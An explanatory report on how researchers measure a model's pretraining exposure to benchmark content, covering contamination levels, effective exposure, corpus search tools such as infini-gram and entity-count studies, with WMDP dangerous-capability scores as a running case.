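# How often an evaluation's underlying skill appears in pretraining data, and what that means for dangerous capability results

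## What it means for a skill to appear in training data

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Almost everything it can state about the world comes from its training text. Exposure is the number of times text bearing on a particular fact or skill appeared during that training, counting repeats. Two models with the same score on a chemistry test can differ widely in exposure. One may have trained on thousands of pages that spell out the answers, and the other on little more than general principles.

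The difference matters for any test, and especially for a dangerous capability evaluation, which checks whether a model has knowledge or skills that could contribute to severe harm, such as making biological weapons. Companies use the results to decide how to release a model. If a high score rests on a few memorised passages, the model may fail on a similar question that no test contains. Removing a handful of documents from the training data will probably not lower the score much if it rests on a large literature.

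### Pretraining corpora and later training

Developers train a model in stages. In the longest, pretraining, the training software adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token in a vast body of text, the pretraining corpus. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released *Dolma*, a research corpus of about 3.1 trillion tokens, or 2.3 trillion words, which is roughly four tokens for every three words. It holds 4.4 billion documents, each a web page, scientific paper, code file, social media post or book. Documents vary widely in length, so Dolma's 56,000 books make up about 0.001% of its documents but 0.2% of its tokens.

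Other corpora are several times larger. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives 300 billion tokens for Pythia (a suite of research models from 2023), 15.6 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most useful recent example for studying exposure because its developers published the data as well as the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, from which the developers drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion. Web pages supply 76% of the mix, academic PDFs 14%, code 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks 0.04%.

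Models can also be exposed to a skill after pretraining. The Olmo developers next trained on 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic text, including 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer flashcards generated from Reddit. They call this stage midtraining. Post-training follows, using instructions, preferences between answers, and tasks with a reward for success. Each stage adds exposure, sometimes to the test questions themselves. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. A search of the pretraining corpus alone would not have covered that dataset. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

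Anyone can run such a search on an open-data model, meaning one whose training corpus is published, such as Olmo or Pythia. Most models do not allow it, because some companies release a model's parameters, or weights, but not its training data, and others release neither. For most models, outsiders know roughly how much text was used but very little about its contents. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. Of the 27 that offered weights but only limited access to the materials behind them, 23 disclosed the size of the corpus, but none disclosed its breakdown by domain in enough detail to pass. No release of any kind met the audit's standard for reporting overlap between training and test data. Newer releases were not reliably better. Between one release and the next in the same family, scores fell in 11 comparisons and rose in six.

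### WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes several ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it already considers safe. It can also test for one skill that experts believe limits attackers, or compare how far novices with and without the model get through a simulated portion of an attack. Benchmarks are the cheapest of these methods, but according to the report, they often connect only indirectly to real-world risk.

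The report lists WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, as a commonly used benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Blind guessing scores 25%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark was being written, scored 82% on biology, 55% on cybersecurity and 65% on chemistry. Developers have used WMDP in their own safety reporting. For example, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* takes biology and chemistry scores from Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

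The questions are proxies because a public list of questions about building weapons would itself help people build them. Li and colleagues therefore asked about precursors, close neighbours or components of the hazardous knowledge. Experts then flagged anything sensitive for removal. Two models scored about as well on the 122 withheld biology questions as on the public ones, both before and after a procedure meant to erase the knowledge. This is decent evidence that the biology proxy tracks hazardous knowledge, though it comes from only two models.

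A WMDP score is easier to read when it is low. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas one with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. (A model can also pick out some of the right answers from the options alone, without the question.)

The biology questions are suitable for studying exposure because they were written from published papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, so the underlying knowledge was in public text before the benchmark existed. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold such knowledge, accordingly treats WMDP's content as overlapping substantially with pretraining data, but it does not quantify the overlap.

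### Five levels at which a test item can be in a corpus

Whether a test question is in a model's training data depends on what counts as being "in" it. A harmless example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, which includes the task of flattening a nested list, meaning turning [1, [2, [3, 4]]] into [1, 2, 3, 4].

| Level | What a training text must contain to count | For the list task |
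|---|---|---|
| The item verbatim | The test item word for word, formatting aside | MBPP's own task description, copied from a public repository |
| A semantic duplicate | A differently worded task such that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item | Someone else's function for flattening nested lists |
| The fact | The piece of knowledge that the item asks for or turns on | A tutorial explaining that Python's isinstance function can tell whether an element is itself a list |
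| The procedure | The method that the item needs, applied to anything | Code that adds up file sizes in folders within folders by calling itself on each inner folder |
| The subject | Anything from the same field | Any computer program |

The definitions of the verbatim copy and the semantic duplicate follow Spiesberger and colleagues, who found a semantic duplicate of this task in Olmo 3's midtraining data. MBPP's solution keeps a stack of lists still to be unpacked, while the function in the training data calls itself on every inner list. A search for the benchmark's wording would not find the duplicate.

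If a developer filters out every verbatim copy of the MBPP item, the count at the top of the table falls to zero. The count at the bottom is 167 million, the number of GitHub code documents in the Olmo 3 pool. Both are accurate counts of the training documents that contain the task, so a count is of little use unless its level is stated. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also points out that removing the exact questions leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data made from them, any of which can still point a model towards the answer.

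Which level is informative depends on the question. WMDP's biology questions mainly test knowledge, and for many of them a researcher can search for documents that state the fact. About 600 of the cybersecurity questions require the model to interpret a function in a program or a packet of network traffic. If the function was invented for the question, no document states the answer, and a count of relevant facts will be near zero even if the model trained on many similar problems. For those questions, the model's exposure is mostly to the procedure, which is far harder to search for than a fact.

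### From raw counts to effective exposure

After choosing a level, a researcher must also choose a unit. Occurrences are all the places where the text appears, so a handbook that uses a term 300 times adds 300 to the count. Documents are the texts that contain it at least once, so the same handbook adds one. The share of tokens is the length of the relevant text divided by the length of the corpus, and it is tiny for any single fact. For example, 250 documents of 700 tokens each would make up about three in every hundred million tokens of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's mix.

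None of these figures gives the number of times that the model trained on the text, because developers do not run through every source exactly once. They skip parts of some sources and repeat others. Effective exposure corrects for this. It is the count in each source multiplied by the number of passes that training made over the source, added up over all sources:

E = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

Effective exposure is the sum of n × p over all sources, where n is the number of relevant documents in a source and p is the number of passes training makes over them. Suppose 200 web pages state a fact and training covers them once, while 50 documents in a favoured source also state it and training covers those four times. The raw count is 250 documents, but the effective exposure is 200 × 1 + 50 × 4 = 400, and half of that comes from the 50 documents.

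For Olmo 3, the number of passes over each source is its token count in the training mix divided by its token count in the pool, both of which are published.

| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
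| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A hundred relevant documents among the mathematical pages produce about 450 exposures on average, and a hundred among the ordinary web pages produce about 55. Wikipedia gets less than one full pass, and roughly a third of it is left out of this stage.

The averages don't show a second layer of repetition. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and estimated quality, then repeated the better ones, a practice called upsampling. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. If two pages state the same fact, one may therefore be dropped while the other is repeated seven times. Upsampling may also not be visible in the published files. Soldaini and colleagues note that their software can upsample by reading the same files repeatedly.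 A search of those files would then find one copy of a text that the model trained on several times.

Counts made before deduplication, the removal of repeated text, err in the other direction by overstating how often a passage appears in the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word English sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Anyone counting a phrase from that sentence could mistake the copies for widespread discussion. The Olmo team's deduplication cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, so a count made before that step is a poor guide to what the model trained on.

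Pythia shows both effects, because its developers trained one set of models on a corpus called the Pile and another on a deduplicated version. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), that was just under one pass over the original and about one and a half over the deduplicated version, which has only 207 billion tokens. If a passage had 1,000 near-identical copies in the Pile, a model trained on the original would see it almost 1,000 times, and a model trained on the deduplicated version would see it once or twice. But the model trained on the deduplicated version would see a page with no copies more often, about one and a half times on average instead of about once.

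That calculation assumes that deduplication catches every copy, but it misses some. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained with and without deduplication. Among sequences repeated fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, deduplication cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with sequences repeated more than about 100 times, and the paper suggests that near-copies may have slipped through. An exact search of a "clean" corpus can miss them too.

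The sum also has to include every stage of training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model on 10 trillion tokens, then on another trillion selected from the same corpus by a stricter quality standard. Documents that met the stricter standard could therefore appear in both stages.

Even an exact figure for effective exposure would measure how often a model was shown the material, not how much it learned from it. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a document more than a handful of times brought rapidly diminishing returns. So the 400 exposures in the made-up example, drawn from 250 documents, probably teach a model less than 400 different documents would.

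### Contamination and exposure

Contamination is the presence of test items in the training data, either as verbatim copies or as semantic duplicates. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar term, train-test overlap, as the extent to which the test data appear in the training data. It describes a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten programming-contest problems in a set from before 2021 but none in a more recent set. The score on the older problems looked like programming skill but was largely recall of those particular problems.

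Contamination with the test itself makes a WMDP score overstate what a model knows, but exposure to the underlying fact, procedure or subject does not. A model that has trained on forty papers stating an answer, and gives that answer, has the knowledge the question was meant to detect. If that knowledge is dangerous, the danger is real and would remain even if every copy of the test were deleted from the training data. Heavy exposure helps explain a high score but is no reason to mark it down.

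The border between contamination and exposure is not always sharp, and researchers draw it in different places. *DCR* (2025), a method for scoring contamination, uses a four-level scheme whose semantic level covers closely related content as well as equivalents. In its example, a training text saying that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election contaminates a benchmark containing a sentence that names Donald Trump as the 47th US president. By that standard, any paper used to write a WMDP biology question would contaminate the benchmark, as would much of the related literature. It seems more useful to class such papers as exposure, since a model that learns from them learns biology rather than the test's questions.

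One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the training text also helps with questions the test could have included but didn't. Those questions need to come from a different benchmark, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of some benchmark items can also raise scores on items in the same benchmark that have no duplicates in the training set. Scores on related benchmarks mostly don't change.

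## Searching a corpus for exact strings

The simplest way to estimate exposure is to count how often a piece of text, such as a test question, occurs in the training corpus. This finds only verbatim copies, but the count is exact. Scanning trillions of tokens for every question would take far too long, so search tools sort or index the corpus once and then look up each string.

### N-grams and suffix arrays

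An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens or words. The phrase "plants need light" contains two 2-grams, "plants need" and "need light", and one 3-gram. The traditional way to count n-grams is to build a table of every one in the corpus, but these tables grow very quickly as n rises. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Infini-gram* that a table of 5-grams for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would occupy 28 terabytes. Five tokens are also too few to identify a test question, since many unrelated pages may share them.

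A suffix array makes it possible to count strings of any length without such a table. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. The software sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and stores the position at which each one starts. For the word "banana", with positions numbered from 0, the sorted list looks like this:

| Row | Suffix | Starts at | Letter just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
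| 1 | a | 5 | n |
| 2 | ana | 3 | n |
| 3 | anana | 1 | b |
| 4 | banana | 0 | (none) |
| 5 | na | 4 | a |
| 6 | nana | 2 | a |

The suffix array is the third column: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. To count "ana", the software looks for suffixes that begin with those letters. Sorting has put these suffixes next to each other, in rows 2 and 3, so the count is two. The array gives their positions as 3 and 1.

To find that block, the software looks at the middle row, works out which half of the list the block must start in, and repeats the process on that half. With 1.4 trillion suffixes, about 40 halvings are enough to find where the block starts, and about 40 more to find where it ends. Doubling the corpus adds only one halving to each search.

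### Infini-gram and the FM-index

Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, applies this method to tokens instead of letters. Each token takes two bytes and its entry in the suffix array takes five, so the index needs seven bytes per token. One machine indexed RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days, using 10 terabytes of disk space. The indexes cover 5 trillion tokens across RedPajama, Dolma, the Pile and C4. On RedPajama, infini-gram counts a string in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the string is.

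Disk space becomes a problem with raw web crawls because they are much larger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Infini-gram mini* that a suffix array index takes about six times as much space as the text it covers. Their system instead uses an FM-index, a structure common in genetics, which takes 0.44 times as much space as the text.

The FM-index saves space by discarding the text itself and most of the suffix array. It keeps the last column of the table above, the letter just before each suffix, in compressed form. That column is enough to count "ana" by working backwards from its last letter:

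1. Three suffixes begin with "a" (rows 1 to 3). The letters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice.
2. The two suffixes that begin with "na" are in rows 5 and 6. The index can work this out by counting letters, because the n's in the last column come in the same order as the suffixes that start with them.
3. The letters before rows 5 and 6 are both "a", so "ana" occurs twice.

Repeating the same kind of step rebuilds the original text one letter at a time, so the index can replace the corpus. The software keeps only one in every 32 suffix array entries, so to locate a match in the text, it steps backwards until it reaches one of them.

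Xu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes of text this way, and the index takes up 37 terabytes. It covers the Pile, a 17-terabyte filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and seven 2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Indexing took 99 days on one machine and would have taken 19 hours on 137 machines. Searching is slower than with infini-gram, which took 13 milliseconds for a 100-byte string in the Pile, while infini-gram mini took 696. Counting a 1,000-byte string in DCLM-baseline took 25 seconds.

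### What each tool can search for

To check whether a corpus states a fact, a researcher often needs to search for two strings at once. A document that teaches the capital of Mongolia could phrase the fact in dozens of ways, but it probably mentions both Mongolia and Ulaanbaatar. Searching for documents that contain both names therefore finds most of those that teach the fact.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool that can search a corpus for exact strings. It uses Elasticsearch, a search engine that keeps a list of documents for each word, like the index at the back of a book. The tool can count the documents that contain a word or phrase and combine terms with "and", "or" and "not". It covers ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how to extend Elasticsearch to larger corpora by indexing parts separately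 and merging the indexes.

A second component of the tool scans a whole corpus and counts features such as its most common n-grams, source websites and duplicates. Over 60% of the documents in the Pile were duplicates, partly because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. About half of the documents in RedPajama were also duplicates, so document counts in either corpus can be inflated.

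Infini-gram can also search for documents that contain several strings, but the FM-index is poorly suited to this. It can quickly count the matches for each string, but it has to trace every match back to its place in the text to identify the documents. Each trace takes up to about 30 steps, so a string with ten million matches could take 300 million steps. Xu and colleagues consider the operation impractical.

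*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a model's response and finds the longest passages that also occur word for word in the model's training data. It keeps those least likely to match by chance, because they are long or made of rare tokens, and shows up to ten matching documents for each. For one version of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds per response.

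Searching for strings from a model's response can reveal exposure that a search for the test question might miss. When OLMo solved a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one line of its working in a post-training dataset. The line was a calculation of the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210. But many matches are less informative. An AI judge rated the relevance of the top five documents for each response at 1.5 out of 3 on average.

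| Tool | What it covers | What the user enters | Can it find two strings in one document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's In My Big Data | Ten corpora, 35 terabytes | Words or phrases, with "and", "or" and "not" | Yes |
| Infini-gram | Four corpora, 5 trillion tokens | One string of any length, or several combined | Yes |
| Infini-gram mini | Nine corpora and crawls, 83 terabytes | One string of any length, with capitals as written | Not in practice |
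| OLMoTrace | All training data of three OLMo models | A model's response | No, it looks for passages from the response |

### How much of a test question is in a corpus

Searching for a whole question misses copies that differ by a single comma. Xu and colleagues therefore break the question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new one at each word, and search for each string separately. The contamination score, η, is the share of them that occur at least once in the corpus:

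η = number of 50-character strings found in the corpus ÷ number of 50-character strings in the question

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above.

Take a made-up question: "Which gas do plants take in from the air when they make sugar in sunlight?" It is 74 characters long. A 50-character string fits only if it starts at one of the first five words, so there are five strings to search for. The first is "Which gas do plants take in from the air when they" and the last runs from "take" to the middle of "sunlight". The score depends on what the corpus contains:

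| Only matching text in the corpus | Strings found | η | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question word for word | 5 of 5 | 100% | Dirty |
| The question without "in sunlight" | 3 of 5 | 60% | Suspicious |
| The question with "absorb" in place of "take in" | 0 of 5 | 0% | Clean |
| "Plants take in carbon dioxide from the air when they make sugar in sunlight." | 0 of 5 | 0% | Clean |

Replacing "take in" brings the score to zero because all five strings contain those words. The sentence in the bottom row reveals the answer, but it shares at most 46 consecutive characters with the question. A model could learn the fact from a thousand such sentences, and the question would still count as clean.

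### Results for 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied this method to 24 widely used benchmarks, sampling 1,000 items from the larger ones. For reading comprehension tests, they searched for the passage instead of the question. The table gives the share of dirty items for seven of the benchmarks. The last column shows the lowest and highest shares across six Common Crawl snapshots from 2025.

| Benchmark | Content | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | 2025 crawls |
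|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 13.2% | 27.7% | 9.0–13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.8% | 34.1% | 3.1–11.9% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a short description continues | 0% | 0% | 0–0.1% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0% | 0.4% | 0.7–74.2% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0% | 0% | 3.3–40.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0% | 0% | 0.7–2.7% |
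| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 0% | 0.3% | 0–0.1% |

Newer benchmarks are absent from crawls at first and then begin to appear in them. GPQA came out in 2023, after the cut-off dates of both older corpora, and reached 2.7% in the latest 2025 snapshot in the table. Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in 2025, was still almost absent.

The rates don't rise steadily, though. GSM8K's rate went from 0.7% in one snapshot to 74.2% in the next, then fell to 7.3% in the one after. A single web page that reproduces most of a test could cause a jump like this. Xu and colleagues traced GSM8K matches in earlier data mainly to one dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The dataset tests whether models can spot mistakes, so it pairs GSM8K problems with deliberately wrong solutions.

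The researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read the text around each match to check whether the answer appeared with the question. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of dirty questions appeared with the correct answer worded as in the benchmark, and another 2.1% with the answer in different words. In the first 2025 crawl, those figures were 58% and 6.2%, and 30.2% of dirty questions appeared without an answer. Only 1% to 3% of matches were false positives, mostly from very short questions, such as one asking where to buy vegetables.

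These rates describe corpora and crawls and may differ from the rates in a model's training data, because developers usually discard much of a crawl and may also filter out known test questions.

None of the 24 benchmarks tests dangerous knowledge. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public web page that reports the rates, has the same core list. There appears to be no published string search for WMDP in any pretraining corpus, although anyone can submit a benchmark through the web page. Searching the Pile or DCLM-baseline would not help, because both are older than WMDP, but the 2025 crawls could contain copies of it. GPQA is probably a better guide than MMLU to what such a search would find, because experts wrote the questions in both GPQA and WMDP specifically for those benchmarks, while some MMLU questions also appear on quiz websites.

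### How the matching rule changes the verdict

The 20% and 80% cut-offs are conventions, and moving them can reverse a result. In DCLM-baseline, 341 of the 1,000 HellaSwag items were suspicious and none were dirty, so HellaSwag's contamination rate in that corpus is 0% with an 80% cut-off and 34% with a 20% cut-off.

Developers have used different rules to decide when a test item overlaps with the training data. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI flagged an item if it shared a single run of words with the training data. The run was 8 to 13 words long, depending on the benchmark. This flagged over half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing the flagged items barely changed most scores. OpenAI concluded that either the rule flagged too much or contamination had little effect. Google used a much stricter rule for its medical model Med-PaLM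 2. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), a question counts as overlapping only if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appears in a training document. Google left the answer options out of the search because differences in their order and formatting could hide a match.

No single match length suits every test. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out that some test items have fewer than eight words, so a rule based on 8-grams can't flag them. With longer items, a match may be harmless. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which still uses the 13-word rule, found matches for MMLU and two other benchmarks in an educational web corpus, but they came from shared passages and didn't reveal the answers.

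In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) judged rules for flagging contaminated items by how well they identified the items on which a model has an unfair advantage. For each rule, they subtracted the model's score on the unflagged items from its score on the whole benchmark. If a model gets 60% overall and 52% on the unflagged items, the estimated gain from contamination is 8 percentage points. They compared four measures of overlap on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models.

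Three of the measures add up all the matching fragments in an item. The fourth, a new one, counts only the longest match. It worked best overall, detecting a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the others. It was also the only measure that detected any gain on GSM8K, MATH (another mathematics benchmark) or MBPP (the set of Python problems). Adding up fragments can make an item look contaminated when it only shares stock phrases with several unrelated documents. Infini-gram mini's score has the same weakness, because its 50-character strings can match in different places.

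The length of the n-gram greatly affected how many items were flagged. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items shared at least one run of 8 tokens with Llama 1's training data, but only 33.8% shared a run of 10. The larger figure seems closer to the truth, since flagging the extra items increased the estimated gain for the largest Llama model. On almost every benchmark, requiring more than 8 tokens or ignoring strings that occurred only once in the corpus missed items that seemed to have helped the model.

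The best cut-off also varied. For the largest Llama model, it was a longest match covering 8% of an item's tokens on MMLU and 22% on MATH. These figures suggest that counting dirty items misses many partial copies that raise scores, though they aren't directly comparable with infini-gram mini's 80%, which measures something else. Using the best measure for each benchmark, Singh and colleagues estimated that this model gained 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

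But plenty of overlap had no visible effect. On two commonsense benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, the measures flagged up to about half the items, yet no model showed a significant gain. With the most lenient settings, the measures could flag around 90% of GSM8K or MATH, but the Pythia models gained nothing from the overlap, possibly because they were too weak to use what they had seen.

The estimated gain is also only a correlation, and flagged items may simply be easier. There is good reason to expect this on a knowledge test, because a question whose wording often appears online probably concerns a fact that people often write about. A model would be more likely to know that fact even if every copy of the question were removed, so part of the gain could come from ordinary exposure to the fact. Singh and colleagues argue that, for factual questions, only verbatim copies should clearly count as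 contamination.

### What a high count and a zero count establish

A high count for a test question shows that its wording appears many times in the corpus. A model trained on that corpus may answer correctly just by remembering the question, but the count doesn't prove this. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that, in experiments with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, even a test item repeated 144 times could be forgotten if enough other training data followed. A match between a model's answer and a training document also doesn't show that the model learned the answer there, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's matches as causes.

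A count of zero shows that the exact string is absent from the text searched. The search can easily miss a copy with different capitals, an extra space or one changed word. Code is especially prone to this because programmers routinely rename variables when they adapt it, as Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. The search also misses semantic duplicates, and Spiesberger and colleagues found many of them in Olmo 3's training data even though its developers had tried to remove test material.

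A zero count doesn't even rule out word-for-word recall. The conference paper *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* makes this point in its title. A model may be able to piece a passage together from near-copies that a search for the whole string would miss.

For a WMDP biology question, a zero count would mean that the model had not trained on a verbatim copy of the question in that corpus. The corpus could still contain the PubMed paper the question was based on, and many reviews and textbooks that state the same fact.

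## Counting entities and terms

A researcher can estimate a model's exposure to a fact, however it is worded, by counting the documents that mention both of the things the fact connects. For the fact that Dante was born in Florence, these are Dante and Florence. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted documents this way in five corpora for *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, and found that models were much more likely to answer a question correctly when the count was high.

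### From a question to a count

Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking instead of searching for the two names as strings. String search is simpler, but "Florence" could also be Florence Nightingale, and some documents call Dante "Alighieri". An entity linker is a program that works out which person, place or thing a piece of text refers to and attaches an identifier to it. Ideally, it gives "Dante" and "Alighieri" the same identifier, and gives the city and the nurse different ones.

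The method has four steps:

1. Link the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues ran DBpedia Spotlight, a linker that matches text to entries in a database derived from Wikipedia. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. Find the answer entity. They ran the linker on the question together with all its accepted answers, because the extra context made linking more accurate. The most common entity among the accepted answers became the answer entity. The Dante question accepts "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy", so its answer entity is Florence.
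3. Find the question entity. If the question names several things, they chose the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity.
4. Count the documents on both lists. If Dante is in documents 3, 8, 15 and 40, and Florence is in documents 8, 15 and 22, the count is two.

Kandpal and colleagues call the documents on both lists relevant documents, but many of them don't state the fact. The researchers took 300 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, and read one relevant document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and 40% were no help. A partly useful document might name a building's designer but not mention that the building was once the tallest of its kind. If those rates also hold for common facts, about 330 of every 1,000 documents counted contain the answer. The check could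 not measure how many useful documents the linker had missed.

The third step can also inflate a count. Suppose the question were "In which city in Italy was Dante born?" Florence probably appears in more documents with Italy than with Dante, so the method would count documents about Italy and Florence, most of which have nothing to do with Dante.

### How accuracy rises with the count

Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models, and the GPT-Neo family, which was trained on the Pile. The models saw four example questions with answers, then answered new questions from memory alone (closed-book). The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant pretraining documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Its accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold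 increase in relevant documents.

Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. Two models can therefore score very differently on questions with the same document count.

Counting only one of the two entities is much less informative. The number of documents that mention one entity, such as Dante or Florence, also correlates with accuracy across all questions. But among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, neither entity's count predicts accuracy. Single-entity counts seem to correlate with accuracy mainly because famous entities appear alongside many others.

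To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Humans were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the trend in models. However, they could see the Wikipedia text they needed, so this tested reading rather than memory.

The comparison with people is fairer when the models also have the text. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right Wikipedia passage in the prompt, the GPT-Neo models' accuracy fell as the count rose, just as people's did. So the rare questions were, if anything, easier to understand, possibly because they tend to be simple and come with shorter articles. The models' trouble with them in the closed-book test must come from not remembering the facts.

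### Retraining without the documents

A correlation can't show that the documents caused the correct answers, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained another on C4 with some documents deleted. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions. This removed about 30% of the corpus, because common pairs of entities appear together in a huge number of documents.

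Deleting the relevant documents made little difference on questions that originally had few of them, since both models did badly on those. On questions that had many, the model trained without the documents did much worse. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop.

The deletion was crude, though, because it removed everything else in those documents, including other facts about the same entities. It also left the second model with 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose documents they had removed. Comparing these with questions about equally common facts whose documents stayed in the corpus would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

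### Rare facts in recent models

The 2023 results led to some pessimistic forecasts. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and concluded that a model might need a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters to do well on rare facts. A stricter version, which aimed at human accuracy, gave a quintillion (10¹⁸). They didn't expect larger corpora to help much either, partly because different corpora tend to cover the same facts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) reported in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that larger models were better at remembering popular facts but hardly better at obscure ones.

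Models have since become much better at rare facts without getting anywhere near that size. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They separated two things that a normal test mixes together:

- A model has encoded a fact if it can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it.
- A model can recall a fact if it also answers four closed-book questions about it, two of which ask for the fact in reverse (from the answer back to the subject).

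GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The table compares rare and popular facts for Gemini 3 Pro. Rare facts come from the 20% of pages with the fewest views, and popular facts come from the 20% with the most.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Recalled without reasoning first, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
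| Recalled after reasoning, if encoded | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

Models do worse on rare facts mostly because they have trouble recalling them, and letting a model reason before it answers removes much of this disadvantage. A low closed-book score on a rare subject is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned the material. Scores also depend on the test's format. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list, which is the format WMDP uses.

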